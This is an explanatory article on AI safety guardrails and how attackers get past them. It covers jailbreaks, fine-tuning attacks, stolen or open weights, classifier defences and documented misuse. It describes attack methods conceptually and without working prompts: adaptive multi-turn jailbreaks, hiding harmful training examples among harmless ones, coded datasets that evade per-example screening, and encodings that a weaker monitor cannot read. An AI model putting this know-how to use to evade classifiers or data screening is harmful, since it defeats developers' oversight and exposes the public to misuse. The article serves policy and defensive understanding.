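# Jailbreaks, fine-tuning and weight theft: why developers test AI models without their guardrails

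## What guardrails are, and which of them each attack removes

Guardrails are measures AI developers use to try to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as with building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The guardrail most users have encountered is the model refusing a request. Developers also filter inputs and outputs, check accounts, and limit who may use a model. Attackers sometimes get past these measures, so developers of the strongest models also test versions without guardrails to find out how much help an attacker would get if the guardrails failed.

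How many guardrails fail together depends on where they are. Refusal is trained into the model, so copying the model copies it too. Nearly all the others are the developer's own software and staff, which a copy running on someone else's machine doesn't have.

### Weights, and how training sets them

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The program converts the text so far into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers, and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's abilities and behavior both depend on the weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model without asking the developer.

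Developers set a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, they make many small adjustments to the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model has absorbed a good deal of chemistry and virology, among other subjects, but it continues text and does not reliably answer requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

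In refusal training, the developer mixes dangerous requests into post-training and rewards the model for declining them or for giving only a general answer that would not help anyone do harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document the company published with its flagship model, also describes adversarial training, which exposes the model to attempts to trick it so that it learns to refuse those too.

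Removing a model's guardrails need not erase what it learned in pretraining. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 models so that they refused much less often. The models kept their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about chemistry relevant to weapons. Multiple-choice accuracy is a limited measure of dangerous ability, but the result is what one would expect if refusal training mostly changes how a model responds to a request and leaves its knowledge in place.

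### The layers outside the weights

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sums up the company's defences against cyber misuse as trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and "offline detection and threat disruption", which means finding and stopping abusers outside the live conversation.

A classifier is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. OpenAI scans all conversations with Astra in two steps. A fast classifier checks only whether the content touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, a second model reasons about the response, places it in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read Astra's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to its next words. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system holds the text back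 from the user while it runs a further check, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. These activation classifiers need fresh training for every new model because activation patterns differ between models.

In biology, OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers so that they don't fail together. A trick that gets the model to answer should then give no particular advantage against the classifier that checks the answer.

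Account monitoring works on a longer timescale. An account that reaches a set level of risk may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one, with consequences ranging from extra monitoring to a ban. Between those two, OpenAI can switch on a second, stricter refusal boundary for accounts it considers risky. It trained this boundary into Astra, so the measure works partly inside the model and partly outside it. OpenAI emphasizes accounts because of what it presents as a hypothesis, that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. It therefore worries less about one answer that slips through than about a long series.

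The last outer layer is the limit on access. OpenAI gives vetted security professionals a more permissive setting, Daybreak Blue. When asked to write proof-of-concept exploits (code that demonstrates that a security flaw is usable), Astra completes 2.4 percent of the tasks under standard access and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue. Anthropic makes a similar split by offering one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable, for general use, has additional safeguards that block work in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos has the relevant safeguards lifted.

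### Versions of a model with and without guardrails

The post-mitigation model is the version users get, with its guardrails in place. An unmitigated or pre-mitigation model has no guardrails and does not refuse any request it is able to carry out. A helpful-only model is an unmitigated model that the developer has trained to follow every request, often specifically for testing.

Companies have not always kept to these meanings. Bowen and colleagues point to a cybersecurity study in which Meta tested models "without guardrails" and the models still refused. Some safety measure, perhaps refusal training, was probably still in place. Switching off the classifiers removes only one kind of guardrail, so a model may score low on a dangerous task only because it declined to try.

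Developers usually have to make a pre-mitigation model separately, because there is often no point in training when the model is complete but has no guardrails. Bowen and colleagues note that developers may post-train a model for several objectives at once, including refusal, so that it learns to write good code and to turn down requests for malware in the same run. They want a pre-mitigation model to be at least about as capable as the finished one wherever refusals play no part. Stopping the run early would give only a half-trained assistant, and the base model has never learned to follow instructions well, so testing the base model would understate what the finished assistant could do.

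A developer can remove a model's refusals by running post-training again without the part that teaches them, or by training them away afterwards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes its helpful-only snapshots as models from which safeguards and other harmlessness training "were removed", which could describe either method. Anthropic tested several of these snapshots alongside several that had gone through broad safety training. In July 2026, it ran both kinds of Claude Opus 5 model through a test of harmful influence campaigns. The fully trained model refused, which alone would not have shown whether it could run a campaign. The helpful-only version fell well short of running one on its own.

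A helpful-only model is still a separately trained model, and it can score higher or lower than the finished one. When OpenAI asked Astra to predict how mutations change the function of a human protein, the finished model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. On a task about which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the finished model scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45. These gaps are small and may be noise. OpenAI says it reports the higher score for the protein task.

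For other biology tests, OpenAI gave the questions to the ordinary model instead of a helpful-only version and counted each refusal as a correct answer. On a set of 60 questions about laboratory know-how, this raised Astra's score from 63 to 90 percent, above the 80 percent that OpenAI uses as a warning level. The higher score is an upper limit, because a model with no guardrails would surely have got some of the refused questions wrong.

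### How the distinction entered company policy

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, committed the company to running the same evaluations on a model before and after mitigations and recording both results on a scorecard. The scorecard rated cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats on a scale from "low" to "critical". The pre-mitigation result was to guide how heavily OpenAI guarded the model and how much its mitigations had to achieve, while the post-mitigation result decided whether the company could release it.

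For its pre-mitigation result, OpenAI planned to test the "worst known case". It would test base models with the best prompts it could devise, and also versions fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse, with no mitigations in place. A helpful-only model merely follows requests, while a version fine-tuned for misuse has had extra training to make it good at the harmful task, as a determined attacker's copy might have.

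The word "known" limits the tests to methods that have already been discovered. In one of the framework's example scenarios, staff discover a much more effective way of prompting and then forecast that a model still in training will reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity within six months. Partly for such reasons, OpenAI planned to repeat the tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods) more than doubled.

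OpenAI later renamed the scorecard but roughly kept the old division. Under *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, Capabilities Reports assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and separate Safeguards Reports cover how the guardrails are designed and the evidence that they work.

### Four routes past the guardrails

The 2023 framework also distinguishes between containment measures, which reduce the risk from someone possessing the model, and deployment mitigations, which reduce the risk from someone using it. Attacks divide in much the same way. An attacker faces every layer described above while the model stays on the developer's servers, but at most the trained refusals after obtaining the weights.

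A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its guardrails should block. It doesn't change the weights, so it overcomes the model's refusals only in that conversation. On a well-defended service, the answer also has to get past the classifiers, and OpenAI stresses that jailbreak tests on the model alone measure only one of several layers of defense.

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through a hosted service. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer can then use that copy without holding the weights. Examples that teach the copy to comply with every request weaken or remove its trained refusals. Developers usually screen the examples for this reason, but Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers readily got around the screening.

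An attacker may have the weights because the developer published them, as with an open-weight model, or because someone stole them. The attacker can then fine-tune the model on private machines with any examples, without anyone screening them. An attacker might also obtain a copy that already lacks guardrails, through a break-in, a leak or an insider's help. Such copies exist partly because safety testing requires them. Bowen and colleagues accept that making helpful-only models outside the usual training process can add to a company's security risk, but argue that strict access rules can contain it.

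| Route | Access the attacker needs | Guardrails it removes | Can the developer still notice and respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | An ordinary account | Trained refusals, for as long as the jailbreak works; classifiers only if it beats them too. Account monitoring and access limits remain | Yes. It can block answers, repair the weakness and suspend the account |
| Fine-tuning through a hosted service | An account with fine-tuning rights, and a set of examples | Trained refusals in the customer's copy. Classifiers and account monitoring remain if the developer applies them to such copies | Yes. It can inspect the examples and the use of the copy, and withdraw it |
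| Fine-tuning of weights the attacker holds | A downloaded or stolen copy, and hardware to train and run it | All. Training undoes the refusals, and the outer layers were never there | Hardly. It cannot see the use or recall the copy |
| Access to an unmitigated copy | A break-in, a leak or an insider's access | All. There are no refusals to undo | Perhaps, while the copy is on its own systems. Once the copy has left, hardly |

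Attackers can combine these routes. Someone who steals the post-mitigation weights still has to remove the trained refusals, and fine-tuning is the obvious way to do it. Jailbreaks also work on downloaded weights, where nobody watches the failed attempts. Bowen and colleagues see a further risk that people will take their time developing attacks on open-weight models, and that some of those attacks may also work on models whose weights the developer has never released.

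## Jailbreaks of models that run on the developer's servers

An attacker with only an ordinary account has to get past the model's trained refusals and any classifiers, and keep the account open to ask more questions.

A successful jailbreak tends to stop working soon, because the developer can change the defences for every user at once. In June 2026, Anthropic learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the guardrails of Claude Fable 5. Less than three weeks later, it had a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The company also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it says that this lets it research jailbreaks and act on them, and that the policy has real downsides with customers.

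### Families of attack

The simplest jailbreaks send one disguised request, for example one written in an unusual encoding. Others spread the request over a conversation so that no single message looks alarming. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses each refusal to decide how to reword the request, then tries again. A second language model can automate this process.

These methods vary widely in how well they work against current models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with HackAgent, an open-source toolkit from the AI Security Lab at AI4I in which one model attacks another. The study used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, making hundreds of thousands of attempts. Whenever an attack seemed to have worked, three judge models rechecked the answer and voted on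 it. Both models resisted most attacks. According to the lab's summary, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), fixed disguises have almost stopped working, and adaptive attacks account for most of the remaining successes. A likely reason is that a developer can train against a disguise that stays the same, while an adaptive attack keeps producing new ones.

Longer conversations usually help the attacker, but not always. Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, attacked 15 models with single messages and then over several turns. Single messages succeeded between about 2 and 65 percent of the time, and multi-turn attacks between about 8 and 88 percent. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.19 to 11.16 percent, and for GPT-5.4 from 2.74 to 24.68 percent. But multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single messages against Amazon's three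 Nova models. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by about 45 percentage points. People who use a product built on such a model usually can't see which setting the product's maker chose.

### Why testers look for universal jailbreaks

Success rates like Cisco's measure single attacks, but someone planning serious harm would probably need many answers. Suppose a project takes 20 of them and the attacker's method works one time in ten. The attacker will need about 200 attempts on average, and 180 of those will fail where the developer can see them. A method that works nine times in ten needs about 22 attempts and leaves about two failures. These numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent of one another, but having fewer failures for the developer to notice is the main reason a universal jailbreak is much more useful to an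 attacker than a prompt that happens to work once. Whoever finds a universal jailbreak can also pass it on to people with no skill at jailbreaking.

"Universal" here refers to the range of requests. A universal jailbreak of one model may do nothing to another.

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a class of them. In a later post on rating jailbreaks, Anthropic adds that when causing harm takes several steps, a broader jailbreak is more likely to cover them all.

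### How hard jailbreaking has become

Much of the independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose staff pose as attackers to test companies' guardrails. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

Some models take much more effort to jailbreak than others. AISI tested two leading models released six months apart, looking in each for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier model. The later one took more than seven hours, and the experts had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. Two models are too few to establish an industry-wide trend, and AISI says that basic, widely available jailbreaks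 still worked on some systems in its latest tests.

Biology is also among the best-defended domains. AISI's *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) put the time needed for a jailbreak at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. According to AISI, such gaps arise because some classifiers target only one kind of misuse, and because a category with few harmless uses is easier to block without annoying legitimate users. Coverage is incomplete even within a category, and AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

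AISI found almost no relation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks. In data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. A capable model may even be easier to attack if its monitor is less capable than the model, because the attacker and the model can then converse in a language or encoding that the monitor doesn't understand. AISI attributes the differences between systems mostly to how much effort each company put into its defences.

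In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program carries out an attack, hours of expert time are a poor measure of its difficulty, and money may be a better one. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took less than $300 to jailbreak. For Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

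The $14,000 is a minimum, and nobody knows how much higher the true price is. That amount would deter a curious amateur, but hardly a government or a well-funded criminal group. An attacker who doesn't need the best model can also choose one that costs $300 to break, so one company's strong guardrails mainly protect the public from what only that company's model can do.

Before Fable's launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking it, and Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak for its cyber capabilities. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* (Bansal) mentions a separate bug bounty, in which outsiders are paid for finding flaws, that ran for over 1,000 hours with the same result. These findings don't conflict with AISI's unbroken record of success, which covers models released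 up to October 2025. Fable does seem harder to break than those models, but it is difficult to say by how much, because total hours across many teams aren't comparable with the time one expert took to succeed.

### What classifier defences cost

Many cybersecurity tasks look the same whoever asks for them. A defender searches a program for flaws in order to fix them, and an attacker runs the same search in order to exploit them. Anthropic has its classifiers for Fable distinguish four categories of request:

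| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
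| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that existing tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to an attack | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

The precautionary blocks form what Anthropic calls a safety margin. A classifier will always misjudge some requests near its boundary, so Anthropic sets the boundary well within the range of harmless requests, where a mistake is unlikely to do damage. The margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier still reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

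When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, the system notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Bansal puts the rate of these fallbacks at launch below 5 percent. That figure includes both justified and mistaken blocks, and the rate surely varies widely between users, from novelists who may never be blocked to security engineers who may be blocked all day.

Blocking a jailbreak can cause more false alarms. The classifier that Anthropic trained to detect the Amazon technique also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Guardrails also require staff. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's guardrails by moving people from other teams.

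In biology, Anthropic started with a very broad classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed general access to Fable by weeks or months. The company later spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution", the rules that distinguish blocked from allowed content, to exempt harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. Some of a classifier's interference with harmless uses is therefore temporary. But a narrower classifier leaves less room for error, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past it can reach material that is closer to dangerous.

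### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Amazon jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw a commercial model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

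The government gave no details of its concern in the letter. Anthropic later said that officials had learned of the Amazon researchers' report, in which Fable identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic answered that this had given nobody a new ability. In its tests, several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic called the case borderline for Fable's guardrails and said the technique had gotten Fable to do only routine defensive work.

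That description is a little generous. Anthropic's own list classes writing exploits as high-risk dual use, which Fable's classifiers are supposed to block, so the guardrail did fail. Anthropic argues more convincingly that the failure made little difference because so many other models would have done the same task. It also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined the guardrails before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

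The episode left open what kind of jailbreak justifies recalling a model. Anthropic argued that every guardrail in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that recalling models over them would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers. But officials who hear of a bypass three days after a launch can't immediately know how narrow it is, and a suspension gives them time to find out.

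With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. The draft that Anthropic published scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many distinct offensive tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
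- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique

The sum gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, for instance when there is no quick fix, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational.

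Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw. Based on Anthropic's findings, the Amazon technique would presumably also score zero. Measuring against existing tools makes sense for judging what one jailbreak adds. But when those tools include rival models and all of them improve together, a jailbreak of any one can keep looking minor while the help available to an attacker grows.

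### How much capability a jailbreak recovers

A jailbroken model may comply but give a poor answer. Most jailbreak tests count how often a model complies, and a judge may count a detailed, confident reply as a success even if the content is wrong.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the quality of jailbroken models' answers. Hardly anyone can check whether instructions for a weapon would work, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, for example in mathematics and biology. They then used eight representative jailbreaks to get past the refusals and compared the results on five benchmarks with what the models could do normally. The jailbroken answers were consistently worse, a loss the researchers call the jailbreak tax. All the jailbreaks got models to do the mathematics they had learned to refuse, but accuracy fell by as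 much as 92 percent.

A loss of accuracy that large would make a jailbreak nearly useless for anything that requires careful reasoning, and novices would be hurt most because they can't tell good answers from bad ones. But 92 percent is the worst case, and a model trained to refuse arithmetic may not behave like one trained to refuse questions about pathogens.

AISI's tests of commercial systems led it to a very different conclusion. It says its universal jailbreaks reliably extract forbidden information "with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model with no safeguards". Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each team chose its jailbreaks. Nikolić and colleagues took a representative set and measured the results. When AISI compared the time needed to break different systems, it counted only strong universal jailbreaks that produced answers nearly as accurate as an unguarded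 model's. If a jailbreak had ruined the answers, the experts would have kept working.

Both results can be true, because many jailbreaks make a model less capable, but skilled people with enough time can find ones that hardly do. AISI's comparison of the 10-minute and seven-hour jailbreaks is weaker evidence on this point because it measured compliance. AISI warns that compliance does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

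AISI's finding matters more to a developer estimating the worst case. A large tax on ordinary jailbreaks reduces the harm from casual attackers, but the developer can't count on it against a patient attacker who keeps looking and can recognise a good answer. The tax may also differ from task to task. Anthropic's severity scale takes quality into account. A jailbreak scores lower on capability gain if it produces many outputs of which only some work, because the attacker then needs the expertise to choose between them.

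### Documented misuse

Most of what the public knows about real misuse comes from the developers, who can report only what they detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a large extortion operation that used its programming tool Claude Code, a fraudulent employment scheme run from North Korea, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. It found them through automated checks and staff investigations, and used what it learned to update its classifiers. Its analysts concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in how well they orchestrate the work, and no longer in technical skill.

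Anthropic published a report on AI espionage in November 2025. Its next collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases that the trade publication CyberScoop highlighted include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who ran what CyberScoop calls an exploit foundry.

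Misuse of this kind doesn't always require a jailbreak. A person committing employment fraud can ask for help with a job application or a piece of code, which no sensible guardrail would block. The cases show that criminals and spies want to use hosted models and find them useful, but are much weaker evidence of how often anyone gets past a strong classifier.

In biology, the danger comes partly from models that were released with light guardrails. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* describes a blocked request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic explained that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, had less stringent guardrails because the models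 were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Those guardrails were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. The company says it can't give the same assurance about today's models.

Only one case in the 2026 report involved Fable or the Mythos-class models. It was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's outputs to train a copycat. This is encouraging but early evidence. Fable was available to the public for only about two months of the period the report covers, and the report includes only operations that Anthropic noticed.

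### Planning for a jailbreak that nobody has found

Thousands of hours of failed attacks don't prove that no jailbreak exists. Bowen and colleagues point out that tests of a guarded model give only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could cause, because attack techniques keep developing and nobody can list every possible exploit. The failed attacks do show roughly how much effort a jailbreak would take for those testers using those methods. The next attacker may have a method the testers lacked, such as AISI's automated technique, which was not public when many current defences were designed.

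In its plans for Fable, Anthropic doubts that any company can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, and considers it likely that someone will eventually find a universal one. It aims to keep most jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very expensive, and catch successful ones quickly through monitoring. If this works, an attacker would spend a great deal on a universal jailbreak that may stop working soon after its first use. The plan depends heavily on how quickly monitoring detects jailbreaks, and outsiders have far less evidence about that than about the classifiers.

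Even a guardrail that eventually fails has some value, because it delays misuse. AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable models create a gap between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when malicious users can get it cheaply. In that time, software companies can repair flaws and governments can prepare. The gap closes as other developers' models reach the same level of ability, so its length also depends on those developers' guardrails. Alongside its ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards that consists entirely of defences some developers already use. The companies whose models broke for under $300 could make them considerably more expensive to break by adopting these existing defences.

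## Fine-tuning through a developer's own service

Many companies want a model that writes in their house style or sorts their own kinds of documents. Prompts alone don't always achieve this, so some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. An attacker can use the same service to get a copy of the model that answers harmful requests without being tricked. Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute that studies AI policy, therefore considers a closed model that customers can fine-tune much closer in risk to an open-weight model than the word "closed" suggests.

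### How the service works

The customer uploads a file of example requests, each with the answer the model should give, and the developer trains a private copy of the model that never leaves the developer's servers. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, calls for at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50.

Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, which covers OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, describes a cheaper alternative to adjusting every weight, called low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. A model's weights form large grids of numbers. Adjusting every number in a grid of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns would mean training about 16.8 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation restricts the change to the product of two thin grids, for example 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Together these hold about 131,000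 numbers, less than 1 percent as many.

### Why a little training undoes refusals

In the 2023 experiments behind the Stanford HAI brief, fine-tuning two models on 10 openly harmful examples overrode many of the guardrails in both. Microsoft tells customers that 10 examples are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses. That may be true when the aim is to teach a useful skill, but refusals are easier to weaken.

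The likely reason is that pretraining has already given the model information about weapons and malware, so the attacker's examples only have to make it more willing to answer. Refusal seems to work in much the same way across topics. After the Stanford training, one model became more willing to give bomb-making instructions and malware code, although the researchers had trained it on neither task. They concluded that fine-tuning had broadly removed the guardrails and exposed behaviour that was already there.

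Such training can also damage the model's answers, though, and how often that happens is a matter of dispute.

### The contest over training data

The Stanford researchers spent $0.20 to train a model on the 10 harmful examples through OpenAI's service. Providers responded to such results by screening what customers upload. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models its customers could tune, describes an automatic check of training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If any of this content exceeds a severity threshold, which customers can't change, the training job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which categories were responsible.

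Screening stops someone who uploads a file of plainly harmful examples, but it works less well when those examples are a small part of a large file. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for attacks of this kind, includes this method. A stricter screen would catch more of these files, but it would also reject more files from honest customers, whose medical or legal documents may contain upsetting material.

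Attackers can also make every example look harmless. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, credits Halawi and colleagues with showing that datasets can be "pointwise-undetectable". The harm comes from what the model learns from all the examples together, so checking them one at a time can't detect the attack, however accurate each check is.

Halawi and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4 in 2024. Their fine-tuned copy still refused harmful requests in ordinary language and complied only when the conversation was in a code. According to another survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), this attack defeated four layers of defence: data screening, extra safety examples mixed into the customer's training, tests of the finished model, and classifiers on its outputs.

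The attack has drawbacks. Teaching the model a code takes a lot of extra computing, and the model can express less when it has to answer in code. The codes were also simple enough that a provider could learn to recognise them, so such attacks may not stay hidden for long, according to the survey.

### Jailbreak-tuning

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025) described a cheaper method that gave stronger results. They trained models to be especially susceptible to a particular jailbreak, then used that jailbreak on them. They attacked the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune at the time: five OpenAI models up to GPT-4.1, three Gemini models and Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI screened the training data, as did Amazon, which hosted the Claude service, but Google did not. To get past the screening, the researchers hid the harmful examples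 among harmless ones.

They then put 60 harmful requests to each model. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1, with 0 for a refusal and higher scores for specific, convincing answers. The best form of jailbreak-tuning consistently scored 0.8 or more. Several strong jailbreaks used on models without extra training scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the others. GPT-4o scored only about 0.35 after training on harmful examples without a jailbreak.

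A training job on a closed model cost $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours. GPT-4.1 took less than an hour in total, including 10 minutes of engineering work. In several cases the newer models seemed more vulnerable than the older ones. The researchers don't know why adding a jailbreak to the training helps so much. FAR.AI had earlier guessed that the jailbreak concentrates the training on one weak point.

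That guess came from tests in early 2025 on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller version of R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Before training, all four refused almost everything and scored no higher than 6 percent for harmfulness. Afterwards, they all scored above 80 percent. The researchers held R1's weights, so no provider could screen its training. The closed models ended up about as compliant, so their providers' screening had made little difference.

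Screening still makes attacks less effective. Because Google didn't screen, Murphy and colleagues could test diluted and entirely harmful sets of examples on the same models. Compared with the diluted set, the entirely harmful one raised harmfulness by around 50 percentage points on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but only by 10 to 20 on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already very susceptible. A screen that forces attackers to dilute their data therefore protects some models much better than others. Murphy and colleagues suggest that providers set its strictness according to how susceptible each model is.

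They also found that jailbreaks that work better as plain prompts tend to work better in training. If this pattern holds, a developer could find its worst fine-tuning weaknesses by testing jailbreaks as prompts, which takes less work than fine-tuning. The researchers caution that they had few data points, especially for strong jailbreaks.

### Whether the tuned model still gives good answers

As with jailbreaks, a high harmfulness score doesn't mean an answer is correct. In one of FAR.AI's early runs, R1 scored over 93 percent for harmfulness and refused only 1.7 percent of requests. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the model had stopped reasoning and that its answers were much worse. They instead reported results from a different version, whose answers they had checked for detail.

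Prompt jailbreaks often make a model less accurate, a loss known as the jailbreak tax, which Nikolić and colleagues measured. Murphy and colleagues argue that fine-tuning may avoid it. They tested four fine-tuned OpenAI models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and three did about as well as before tuning, while GPT-4.1 mini did worse.

Results for small models are less favourable to the attacker. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) covers six jailbreak-tuned open-weight models of 4 to 14 billion weights. After the tuning, their performance on general tasks fell by an average of 13.4 percent, and the share of their summaries that contradicted the source text rose by an average of 41 percentage points. On a test of help with cyberattacks, three of the six did worse than with their guardrails in place.

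Small models may be easier to damage, or Halloran's training may have been rougher than the commercial services' training. A multiple-choice exam would also miss some of the damage, since a model can pick the right option and still invent facts in a long answer. Murphy and colleagues say that releasing any fine-tunable model also releases an equally capable "evil twin". Their evidence supports the claim that the twin is willing to help, but they offer much weaker evidence that it is equally capable, because they didn't test whether the harmful answers were right. They acknowledge that public tests of such knowledge could themselves serve as instructions.

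### What providers check after training

After screening the data, OpenAI tests each finished copy in 13 safety categories and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft's older guide describes a similar step, in which an automated tester holds simulated conversations with the tuned model. Both companies tell the customer which categories failed, which helps an honest customer repair the data but also shows an attacker what they still need to hide.

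These tests miss a copy that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase or code, because the tester won't know to use it. The categories are also broad. OpenAI's list includes hate, violence, self-harm and "illicit" advice, but has no separate category for biological weapons or hacking.

Fine-tuning doesn't alter classifiers that check the tuned copy's answers as a customer uses it, so they are harder to avoid. FAR.AI said after its early tests that a simple output filter would have stopped its attacks on the closed models, and complained that developers barely seemed to be trying. An attacker can disguise the answers too, as Halawi and colleagues did, but this makes the answers worse. Murphy and colleagues found that on GPT-4, jailbreak-tuning, which an ordinary filter could catch, produced a significantly more harmful model than the coded attack.

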